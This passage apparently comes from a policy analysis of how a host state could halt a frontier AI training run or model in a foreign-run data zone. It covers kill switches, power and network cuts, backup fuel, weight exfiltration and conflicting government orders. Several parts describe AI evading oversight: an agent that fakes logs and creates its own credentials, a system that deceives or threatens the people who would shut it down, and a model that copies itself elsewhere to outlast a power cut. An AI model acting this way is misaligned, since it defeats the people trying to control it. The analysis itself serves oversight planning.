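If the authorisation lasts a week, refusing to renew it might stop the run six days too late. Guaranteeing a stop within the hour would require renewing the chips' authorisation at least every hour, and a failed connection or a fault at the issuing office could then idle the whole zone, at a cost of $750,000 an hour. In its simplest form, the method also cannot stop jobs individually, so it would shut down the model serving users along with the one in training.

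The political objection is harder to answer. Whoever issues the authorisations can switch off the zone for any reason, including a trade dispute. If the issuer is an American chip maker, the US government could order it to withhold authorisations, and Saudi Arabia would have built a 500 MW site that runs only as long as Washington consents. Nvidia has also raised a security objection, arguing that hackers could exploit a kill switch in its chips.

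If the host, guest and home states shared the power to stop the chips, they could still halt the zone, but the approval rule would determine how many of them had to act. If the chips needed approval from all three, any one state could stop the zone by withholding its own. If two approvals were enough, no state could halt the zone alone, and two could keep a run going over the third's objection, even if the model were attacking the third state's hospitals.

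## What happens when the host cuts power or network links

If the operator refuses to stop the training run in the imagined zone, or nobody there answers the phone, Saudi Arabia can still cut the site's power and network links from outside. Its engineers can open the switches at the substation and unplug the fibre-optic cables. This may breach the hosting agreement, but it requires no credentials and no help from either company. Neither cut is certain to stop the run, because data centres have batteries and generators to replace grid power, and training can continue without the internet if the data is already on site.

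### When a power cut makes sense

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly.

One proposed sequence of six responses puts a power cut last because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and a compulsory network cut. A government would need to cut power only if these had failed. They could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the system had turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because the people in charge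 did not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

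The example is deliberately modest. The paper is about moderately dangerous systems that run on machines investigators can identify, but whose software nobody can shut down. In a threat to civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. If an agent could move to new computers faster than anyone could find it, it would probably survive a power cut.

Colgan and colleagues find five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. If the companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), American electricity rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order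 a disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down a single data centre could be "trivially easy", for example by cutting the power or blocking internet access. He is talking about the physical act and the Brown paper is mostly about lawful authority, so they disagree less than it seems. But his remark is too optimistic for a data centre with its own generators.

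The paper also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism because its orders go to the AI company and it gives the electricity company no role.

### What carries over to a Gulf grid

The Brown paper covers only American authorities and finished models in use. Its finding about legal delay applies least to Saudi Arabia, where a minister's phone call would probably be enough to disconnect the zone. Its analysis of network cuts also applies least there. Colgan and colleagues expect that American officials would have to reach many private network companies, and a single missed connection could defeat the cut. In Saudi Arabia, one regulator, CST, licenses the telecoms companies and could instruct all of them in an afternoon.

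This speed also makes the shutdown easier to abuse. If one official can disconnect the zone on the basis of a phone call, anyone who wants it offline has to deceive only that official. A rival company or government could falsify logs to make a harmless run look dangerous, much as the agent in the Brown example falsified logs to look harmless. American courts are slow partly because they give the other side a chance to challenge the evidence.

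The training run would be easy to locate, because a 500 MW site has an address and its own substation. The earlier model would be harder to locate. As the paper points out, serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could do it are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Copies of that model already run abroad, where cutting power from the Saudi grid would not stop them.

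Backup power works the same way in Riyadh as in Virginia, and it decides how long the host would have to wait.

### Batteries and diesel

When the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly. They have to last only until the diesel generators start, which normally takes less than a minute, but designers leave a margin. Powering the whole 500 MW zone for five minutes requires about 42 megawatt-hours (MWh) of battery capacity.

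The generators can then run as long as they have fuel. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 37% of that into electricity, so each kWh of electricity takes about 0.27 litres. At full load the zone would burn 135,000 litres an hour, or 3.2 million litres a day.

The Uptime Institute, which awards data centres their Tier ratings, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one or two days. The zone would need 1.6 million litres to run for 12 hours and 6.5 million to run for two days. Once the tanks were empty, a lorry carrying 30,000 litres would have to arrive about every 13 minutes. Saudi police could turn the lorries back on the public road, so the host could be fairly confident of ending a full-scale run within two or three days, though not within the hour.

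An uncooperative operator could make the fuel last much longer by switching off most of the machines. These figures assume that the site stores enough fuel for two days at full load and that each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts.

| Power still in use | Accelerators running | Diesel per hour | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 250,000 | 135,000 litres | 2 days |
| 50 MW | 25,000 | 13,500 litres | 20 days |
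| 5 MW | 2,500 | 1,350 litres | 200 days |

The training run would be very slow on a tenth of its accelerators, if its software could continue at all. But 2,500 accelerators could run about 150 copies of the earlier model, at sixteen accelerators each. Cutting the grid supply therefore works much better against a training run than against a deployed model, at least when the operator is determined to resist.

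Backup power has already kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent cases. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024. The longest began with a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025. Citing Virginia's environmental regulator, Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that the data centres the substation served used backup power for several days.

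Governments even rely on data centres' ability to keep computing without grid power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators so that households could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Some AI sites, however, have no backup power for their accelerators. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid connection at its new Atlanta data centre was dependable enough to do without generators and batteries for them. Backing up the whole imagined zone would take about 200 generators of 2.5 MW each, yet a power failure would lose at most an hour's work on the training run. If the zone followed Microsoft's design, opening the switches would stop the run immediately. Saudi officials would have to know whether the accelerators had backup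 power before they could count on a power cut to stop the run.

### A zone with its own power plant

Cutting grid power may have no effect if the zone generates its own electricity. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge, which counted 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. Together they have announced about 10.6 gigawatts (GW).

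Most plants of this kind burn gas, and the host can usually cut off the supply. A 500 MW plant that converts 45% of the fuel's energy into electricity needs over 100,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, far too much to store in quantity on site, so the gas would have to come by pipeline. In Saudi Arabia, the state oil company, Aramco, runs the gas network. Engineers could close a valve outside the perimeter, and the turbines would stop soon after the gas left in the pipe ran low. Some turbines can switch to diesel, in which case the host would again have to wait for the tanks to empty.

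Two American cases in the Axios report illustrate this dependence. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned 2.5 GW campus. The site was supposed to be independent, but the decision could contribute to a delay of years. A week later, a much smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel generators.

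A solar plant would be harder to stop from a distance. The zone uses 12,000 MWh a day, and solar panels in the Saudi desert average about a quarter of their rated power over a full day, so the zone would need about 2,000 MW of panels. It would also need about 7,000 MWh of batteries to get through a fourteen-hour winter night, nearly 170 times the capacity of the five-minute backup. If the grid and the solar plant both failed just after sunset, those batteries could keep the run going until morning.

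Solar panels with a capacity of 2,000 MW cover roughly 40 square kilometres, so they would almost certainly stand outside the zone. A private power line would connect them to it across ordinary Saudi land. The host could cut the power by opening a switch on that line, unless the hosting agreement protected it. The host would have to choose between entering the zone and waiting only if the power plant, fuel store and power lines were all inside the perimeter.

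A training run may also be hard to sustain on local power alone. Malik explains in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that training makes hundreds of thousands of accelerators speed up and slow down together, within milliseconds. One of her sources said that turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and that the site has batteries to help smooth the load. A large grid absorbs some of these swings in demand, but a few generators running without it might trip. Cutting the grid connection could therefore stop training even at a site with its own generators, though an operator that had tested its backup with a real training run would probably have fixed the problem.

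### What a sudden cut does to the grid and the building

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the power stations briefly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, other equipment disconnects to prevent damage, which can spread the disturbance.

On 10 July 2024, a failed surge protector on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had battery systems that counted such dips and switched to backup power after the third within a minute. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, found in its review that the data centres' own equipment had caused the drop and that staff had to reconnect the sites by hand. Quartz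 (2026) writes that the grid operator PJM and the local utility Dominion scrambled to prevent widespread blackouts.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the loss at 3.8 GW, the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Earlier accounts, such as *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026), gave about 3 GW. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that electricity flickered for around ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and as far south as Miami. There was no widespread blackout. Dominion insisted that it had not disconnected anyone and that the data centres' control systems had moved them to backup power.

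In May 2026, NERC issued a "level three" warning about data centres. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) compares the warning to a blaring siren. PJM is now considering standards that would require large customers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

The imagined 500 MW zone is a third of the size of the 2024 loss in Virginia. Saudi demand reaches roughly 70 GW in summer, so the zone would account for about 0.7% of the peak and perhaps twice that share on a mild winter night. The grid should cope, especially because the cut would be deliberate. Controllers could lower a power station's output as they disconnected the zone's supply lines one by one, which nobody in Virginia had the chance to do. Saudi controllers would lose this advantage if an official called the substation without telling the control room. Losing a larger site would be more serious. Humain's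 target of 3 GW by 2030, if it were all in one place, would be over 4% of today's Saudi peak, a bigger share than PJM lost in July 2026.

Inside the building, the damage depends on what has backup power. Without batteries, the servers lose any logs they have not yet written to disk, and investigators may need the records of those last seconds. Five minutes of battery power gives the operator time to copy the logs and shut down cleanly, if it is willing to. If the generators supply the accelerators but not the pumps and chillers, the halls overheat within minutes, and the chips slow down and then switch themselves off. That would stop the run, but it could also damage equipment and delay any restart.

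### Remote disconnection in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, looks like a model for a remote switch. It applies to new customers with a demand of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have arrangements, including equipment where necessary, that let the utility curtail their power when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency cuts. The imagined zone would be well over the 75 MW threshold.

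The trigger is a shortage of electricity. The law does not let officials disconnect a data centre because of the program it is running, so it would not solve the legal problem that Colgan and colleagues describe. It also lets ERCOT tell some large customers, before or during a grid emergency, to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators. Either response helps the grid, but switching to generators does not interrupt the computing.

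The useful part of the law for a Saudi zone is its engineering requirement. The customer and the utility must agree on how to disconnect the site, and install any equipment needed, before the site first draws power. A hosting agreement could copy this and add an AI emergency as a second trigger. To halt training effectively, the switch would also have to stop the backup generators from starting. An electrician could easily wire this, but the operator would be accepting a control that disables its own backup power, and a hacker who gained access to it could black out the whole site.

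### The fire at Amazon's data centre in the UAE

The closest real case of a host's authorities shutting down a large Gulf data centre was a response to a fire, not to an AI safety concern. On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the UAE, "objects" struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre there at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. According to the AWS status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the fire.

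The data centre stayed off for hours. AWS was still waiting for permission to restore the power at 9:41 p.m., according to a company update reproduced in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026) reports that the authorities cut power to two clusters of AWS data centres, and that the company expected recovery to take at least a day because the buildings, cooling and power systems needed repairs. At least 60 cloud services suffered serious disruption, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026). The strike itself caused some of that disruption, so the figure overstates the effect of the power cut alone.

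The reports rely heavily on AWS's status page, but the company had no obvious reason to invent an order that kept its customers offline. The case is good evidence that a host's emergency services can shut off a site's backup power, which a distant grid operator could not do, and then decide when power is restored.

The firefighters had advantages that police at the imagined zone might lack. They were responding to a fire, the one emergency for which almost every hosting agreement allows entry, and AWS does not appear to have resisted. If the zone's operator locked the gates and disputed the danger, Saudi officers would have to force their way in to reach the generators, and would then need someone who knew how to shut down all 200. The fire department also was not trying to stop a particular program. Customers with copies of their systems in other countries could keep running them there,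 and a deployed model with copies abroad could keep running too.

### Cutting the network

A network cut is quicker than a power cut and does less damage. Outside users lose access to the deployed model, an AI agent loses contact with the systems it is attacking, and a thief can no longer send the weights out by cable. A network cut is the better choice during a theft, because the outgoing link may stay up after a power cut if the generators are still running.

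Cutting the zone's outside network links would probably not stop the main part of the training run. The accelerators exchange results over cables inside the site, and developers normally store the training data nearby. Reinforcement learning is more exposed because some tasks use outside tools or websites. Those tasks would fail, but tasks in simulated environments on the zone's own machines could continue. The model would also keep any access it had gained inside the building.

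Cutting the network links would also disconnect the developer's engineers in California, who may be the only people who can cancel the job cleanly. They would also stop receiving the logs that might show what the model was doing. The host should therefore ask the developer to cancel the run before it cuts the links, or leave open one restricted, closely monitored connection for the developer's commands. If the model has stolen the developer's credentials, that connection is dangerous too, and the host would do better to close every connection and rely on staff at the site.

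The best place to cut network links is close to the zone. Most of Saudi Arabia's traffic with other continents passes through undersea cables that land on the Red Sea coast, mainly around Jeddah, and on the Gulf coast. Closing a landing station would disrupt banks, airlines and ordinary users, but the zone could still use another cable or a land route through a neighbouring country. In September 2025, damage to cables near Jeddah slowed internet service across the Middle East and South Asia, but Microsoft and others rerouted their traffic.

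A large data centre usually has at least two fibre routes, which leave the site in different directions so that a single digging accident cannot cut both. It may also have private lines that bypass the main public carriers. The host needs a complete map of all these links, because one missed line could carry the model's weights out.

### Satellite links and runs spread over several sites

Even if Saudi Arabia cut every cable, someone in the zone could still use a satellite terminal. At 20 megabits per second, uploading the two-terabyte file of weights would take about nine days. Fifty terminals could do it in under five hours, but police outside would probably notice them. A single slow link is more worrying when an agent is attacking other systems, because short commands need almost no capacity. Saudi Arabia could ask the satellite company to block the terminals, or jam their signals itself,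 and it would have to block or jam mobile phone connections too. It would also have to watch the gate, since someone could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

A network cut has a stronger effect on a run that spans several data centres. If every group of accelerators has to exchange results at each step, cutting the link between two sites stalls both almost immediately. The developer's software could then drop the Saudi site and resume training from a checkpoint on the remaining machines in another country, perhaps within the hour.

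Newer methods require less frequent communication between sites. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets groups of accelerators train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange results. With such a method, the sites on both sides of a severed link could keep training for a while, each with its own copy of the model. A power cut in Saudi Arabia would stop only the Saudi share of the training, and only after the generators ran out of fuel.

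Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about powerful AI systems in general, which run on many machines and so have no single plug to pull. The British government gave a similar reason for rejecting a national kill switch. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that shutting down certain infrastructure would not stop others from developing and hosting the same model elsewhere. That is a fair objection to relying on a power cut to stop a widely copied model, but it is weaker for a frontier training run, because few places have hundreds of megawatts of accelerators ready to take the run over. If one of those places already hosts half of the run, Saudi Arabia needs the government there to cut off that half too, before the developer's software finishes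 restarting.

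## What the operator does when orders conflict

In a dispute over the imagined zone, the operator's duty manager might receive conflicting orders from two governments and have a few minutes to choose which to obey. Suppose, as in the first example, that the operator is an Emirati company with an office in Riyadh, the developer is American and the guest is an EU member state.

An order to stop is easier to carry out than an order to continue. Either the operator or the developer can interrupt the training run alone, but keeping it going requires power, staff and, eventually, the developer's credentials. In most conflicts, the run would therefore stop first, and the governments would then argue about when it could resume.

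### The rules a court would apply later

A court would first ask whether the orders really conflict. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that American antitrust law should not reach conduct that British law allowed. The US Supreme Court found no true conflict, because British law did not require the conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. An operator therefore has little excuse for ignoring a halt order merely because another government dislikes it. For a true conflict, that government has to order the training run to continue or forbid the operator to obey the halt order.

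An operator that obeys the host government's order may have the American defence of foreign state compulsion, under which a company is not liable for what a foreign government forced it to do on that government's territory. A federal court in Delaware accepted the defence in 1970 from oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. Courts generally want a real order backed by serious penalties, so a duty manager who gets a call from a ministry should ask for the order in writing.

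Comity, the respect courts give to other states' laws and interests, is looser. Judges weigh those interests case by case, so the outcome is hard to predict and slow to arrive. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for price-fixing in 2005, and the makers replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. The makers lost a jury trial in 2013, and an appeals court finally dismissed the case on comity grounds in 2021.

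According to the American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law, a state generally may not require people to do something in another country that the law there forbids, or to refrain from something that the law there requires. For computers in Riyadh, this rule of thumb would normally favour Saudi Arabia. But the Kingdom would have agreed to let another state's law apply inside the hub, so the parties would dispute which state's law counts as the local law.

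Governments can also deliberately create a true conflict by passing a blocking statute. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU persons to comply, directly or indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in its annex. Al-Haq, an advocacy group that wants the EU to use the statute more, concedes in *Defending Justice* (2025) that member states have applied it little and inconsistently.

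Penalties partly explain which order an operator follows. Telekom Deutschland cut off the Iranian bank Melli's telephone lines in 2018, after the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, while the maximum German fine for breaking the EU blocking statute, which bans compliance with those sanctions, was €500,000. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that the ban applied even if the United States had not specifically ordered the company to comply, but that courts must also consider whether annulling the termination would cost the company too much.

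The EU's blocking statute forbids an operator to obey a foreign halt order only if the law behind the order is listed in the statute's annex. Adding a law would take too long to help in the first hour of an emergency, because the European Parliament and the Council normally have two months to object. The Commission adopted the regulation adding the US sanctions on Iran in June 2018, and it took effect that August. In Saudi Arabia, a royal order could within minutes forbid the operator to obey a foreign halt order.

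### Worldwide orders

The earlier model also runs in data centres abroad, so a court ordering the developer to stop it would have to decide whether the order covers every copy or only those in its jurisdiction. Two well-known rulings on Google's search results support different answers.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a Canadian company had accused a former distributor of selling its technology as the distributor's own. Google removed 345 web pages from its Canadian site, but the distributor kept moving its products to new pages, and buyers could still find them through Google's other sites. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove the distributor's websites from search results everywhere. The Court added that Google could ask for a change to the order if obeying it would break another country's law.

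Google then won a ruling in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States, and asked the Canadian court to change the order. The judge refused in 2018 because American law allowed Google to list the sites but did not require it to, the same distinction as in *Hartford Fire*.

*Google v. CNIL* (2019) concerned the right to have search engines delist personal information. The French data-protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for delisting results only on its European sites. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law did not require worldwide delisting, partly because other countries balance privacy and free access to information differently. But the court left national authorities free to order it after weighing those interests.

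The courts in *Equustek* and *CNIL* both accepted that a worldwide order could be lawful, and they differed mainly on when to grant one. An order to stop a model that is breaking into hospital systems resembles *Equustek*, because few countries would defend the activity. An order based on a European rule about model documentation is closer to *CNIL*, and a European court would have good reason not to extend it to the copies in Brazil.

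### The guest orders a stop and the host orders the run to continue

Saudi Arabia might want the run to continue because public money paid for it, or want the earlier model kept online because Saudi hospitals use it. In an Extended Hub, the guest has the stronger legal claim if its own law contains a power to halt. The Kingdom would have agreed that the guest's law governs the computing, and its right to enter in an emergency would not entitle it to keep a foreign company's program running. The claims are more evenly matched in a Virtual Hub. Al Tamimi & Company reports that the foreign state's authorities would have powers of "oversight, investigation and enforcement" over customer content, but a Saudi provider owns the machines.

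The developer can act first by cancelling the job from abroad. Saudi Arabia's best response would be to cut the developer's connection before the command arrived and leave the machines running. Few faults during Meta's Llama 3 training needed staff to fix them. If such faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, the imagined run would need skilled help about once every 28 hours. Saudi Arabia could then expect to keep the training going for about a day, or less if the recovery software depended on computers in the United States. Copies of the earlier model already loaded on the machines might keep answering Saudi users for longer.

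A host country can also take over the company. In 1965 the American government told Fruehauf, a trailer maker, to stop its French subsidiary from carrying out a contract to supply vehicles bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, which appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and fulfil the contract. The American government then dropped its demand, accepting that Fruehauf had lost control of the subsidiary. A Saudi administrator would be in a weaker position, because the operator lacks the developer's keys, whereas the French factory had everything it needed to build trailers.

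If the operator disobeys Saudi Arabia, its Riyadh staff could be arrested and its local business could lose its licences. If it disobeys the guest, it faces fines and would probably lose its status as an approved hub operator, though the guest can collect the fines only from assets in Europe or in a country willing to help. The operator would most likely leave the machines on, tell the guest that it was acting under Saudi compulsion, and let the developer cancel the job. It could then truthfully tell Saudi officials that it was unable to restart the run.

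### The host orders a stop and the guest forbids it

Here the operator's choice is easier, although the law may be no clearer. The guest can cite the hosting agreement's promise of inviolability, and the host can cite necessity or any agreed exception. If neither of the host's grounds applies, the guest has the stronger claim against the Saudi state. Its claim against the operator is much weaker, because few courts would punish a company for switching off machines in Riyadh on the orders of Saudi police.

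Saudi Arabia can also act first, since it controls the road, the substation and the fibre-optic cables. The operator risks the arrest of its staff if it defies a Saudi order to halt, and a fine in Europe and a claim for damages from the developer if it complies. Many commercial contracts excuse a failure to perform caused by a government order, which would limit the developer's claim. The operator would almost certainly stop the machines, protest in writing and leave the two governments to settle the dispute.

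The guest state could try issuing a blocking order, but blocking statutes exist to resist foreign laws that reach into a state's own territory. The guest would have to argue that Saudi law is foreign inside a building in Riyadh. That is probably a poor reading of the hosting agreement, since the land remains Saudi.

An order to stop the run and hand over the weights or decryption keys is different from an order only to stop, because nobody can take back a copy. The operator could stop the run but refuse to hand over the weights or keys. Its refusal would be more credible if it had never held the keys.

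### The home state orders a stop that neither host nor guest supports

The United States has a strong claim over the developer, an American company, and a weak one over the Emirati operator. If Saudi Arabia and the guest only object, there is no true conflict and the developer can comply with the US order. The developer can also act from California before anyone else can.

A conflict arises if the host orders the work to continue. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered Dresser France, an American-owned company, to deliver its compressors. Dresser France obeyed the government whose officials could reach its factory, and the first three compressors left Le Havre in August. The United States immediately barred the company from American goods and technology, then lifted the pipeline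 sanctions that November after months of protest from its European allies.

A service provider can carry out such an order without touching anything in the host state. On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner backed by the Russian oil company Rosneft, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data and software for which it had paid in full. Nayara also argued that the sanctions applied under neither Indian nor American law, according to *Microsoft restores services to Nayara Energy amid EU sanctions* (Bizz Buzz).

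Nayara was buying the services from Microsoft's Indian company, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, so an Indian court had a local defendant. The court issued notice of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored all the services just before the hearing. In WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), Nayara credits the court's prompt intervention. But the headline overstates the ruling, because Microsoft restored the services before the judge had to decide whether EU sanctions could excuse the suspension. Microsoft said only that it was talking to the EU about continuity of service.

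The case is good evidence that a foreign legal order can stop a service on another state's soil within days, and that the host's courts can help restore it about as quickly. But the software cut was only part of Nayara's trouble, and no court in Delhi could order shipowners to keep sailing for it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cutback at Nayara's refinery to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

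A Saudi court would find it harder to restart the hypothetical training run. Microsoft was under pressure from the EU, which is not its home state, and it had a large Indian business to protect. An American developer could face prison sentences at home for defying an American order, and would probably accept almost any Saudi civil penalty rather than do so.

An order from a provider's home state can disrupt its service abroad, as the dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC) shows. President Trump imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. According to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, the criminal penalties for an American company that serves a sanctioned person are up to twenty years in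 prison, a fine of $1 million or both.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the ICC. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft described a process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and said that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. The disconnection and the denial can both be true if the official lost his account but the ICC kept its services. The statement does not make clear whether Microsoft or the ICC disconnected him.

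The Netherlands hosts the Court and had promised to protect its work, but it had little influence over the account. Its ministers told parliament that they were talking to service providers to "prevent overcompliance", in which companies do more than the sanctions require. A Saudi government in the same position could also talk to the developer, and offer contracts or threaten to withdraw them, but it could not cancel an American sanction.

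The United States extended its sanctions to the Court itself on 9 October 2026. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) says that one licence lets most dealings continue until 7 April 2027, while another covers certain communications and enterprise software. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urges the European Commission to activate the blocking statute before the first licence expires. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, regards the statute as a last resort, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU's Kallas backs ICC amid US tensions, says court targets war crimes*. As of 9 November, the Commission had set no date for activating it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). A developer in the zone cannot expect the statute to protect it during a sudden halt if the EU needs this long with six months' warning.

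The Emirati operator has more freedom than the developer, but less than it might think. Steptoe notes that the ICC sanctions order defines a "U.S. person" to include American citizens and the foreign branches of American companies, but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. A similarly worded order would bind any American engineers on the operator's staff. The operator's banks might also refuse to deal with it. After Washington sanctioned the Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati in August 2026, the group lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and its account at an Italian bank, and announced its closure within days. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* notes that Italy had not designated the collective as a terrorist group.

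The operator would probably not resist once the developer had cancelled the run. If the operator were the only one able to stop the run, its response would depend on whether Saudi Arabia had ordered it to continue. Without such an order, it would stop the run to protect its chip licences and bank accounts. With one, it would probably keep the run going, because Saudi police could enforce the order on site, and ask Washington for more time.

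### A third state asks for help and nobody responds

Suppose hospitals in Kenya are losing their patient records to an attack from the zone. Kenya has no authority over the operator, but it has a claim against Saudi Arabia. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Many governments accept that this duty also covers the use of computers, though some doubt that it is binding in that context. The duty falls on the state whose territory is used, so Saudi Arabia could not pass it to the guest through the hosting agreement. Kenya would have to make sure that Saudi officials knew about the attack, because Saudi Arabia would breach the duty only if it knew.

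A state with a valid request may still get no help. After the 2007 cyberattacks that led to the first data embassy, Estonian prosecutors asked Russia to help trace those responsible, and Russia refused. In the zone, a request could just as easily go unanswered because no one is sure who should handle it. Saudi officials might refer Kenya to the guest state, whose officials might refer it to the developer, whose staff in California might then treat the request as a routine support ticket.

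Perez describes a fatal accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button, though the law allowed any of them to do so. Giving many people the authority to stop something does not ensure that anyone will, and in the data zone the control for halting training is also harder to find.

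Kenya can first block traffic from the zone at its own networks, much as Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents before it knew who had sent them. Breaking into the zone's computers to stop the run would infringe Saudi sovereignty unless Kenya could justify it as a countermeasure or by necessity. Force would be lawful only in self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack by a private company's model could count as one.

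The operator faces no immediate penalty for doing nothing. Victims might sue it later, and prosecutors might act if its staff had known about the attack and let it continue. But if it stops the run on a false report, the developer could claim compensation for idle machines straight away. Contracts can reduce that risk; Amazon's standard cloud terms, for example, let Amazon suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to a third party. With a similar clause, the operator would probably block traffic to the hospitals' addresses, call the developer and let the training run continue until somebody confirmed the report. Blocking the traffic may be enough if a user is directing the attack, but if the model is doing it, it may find another route within the hour.

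### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of delay

The cost of a false alarm depends mainly on how long the accelerators sit idle. The cost of delaying a halt is harder to estimate, but two past cyberattacks give a sense of scale. The British government estimated that the 2017 WannaCry attack cost the health service £92 million (about $120 million) and led to some 19,000 cancelled appointments. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical claims processor, cost its owner UnitedHealth roughly $3 billion that year.

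A halt is justified if the probability that the alarm is real, multiplied by the damage the halt would prevent, exceeds the cost of stopping. The table gives the lowest probability that would justify each halt, assuming that idle accelerators cost $3 an hour each and that the halt prevents all the damage.

| Length of halt | Cost of halt | To prevent $120 million of damage | To prevent $3 billion of damage |
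|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $1 million | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| One day | $18 million | 15% | 0.6% |
| Two weeks | $252 million | Never worthwhile | 8.4% |

An official who sees a 5% chance of a WannaCry-sized attack should therefore order a one-hour stop and use it to look for better evidence, but that chance would not justify stopping for a full day. These figures leave out deaths, which would favour stopping, and harm to people who depend on the deployed model, which would favour a narrower halt. They also treat each alarm as a separate event. If officials stopped the run for an hour every day, a year of false alarms would cost about $365 million and the developer would leave.

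The calculation also combines losses that fall on different parties. The developer and the operator pay for the halt, while the hospitals pay for the delay. A company that considers only its own losses will wait for much stronger evidence than the table requires, and a foreign government that pays for neither may order a halt on much weaker evidence.

### Halts as economic pressure

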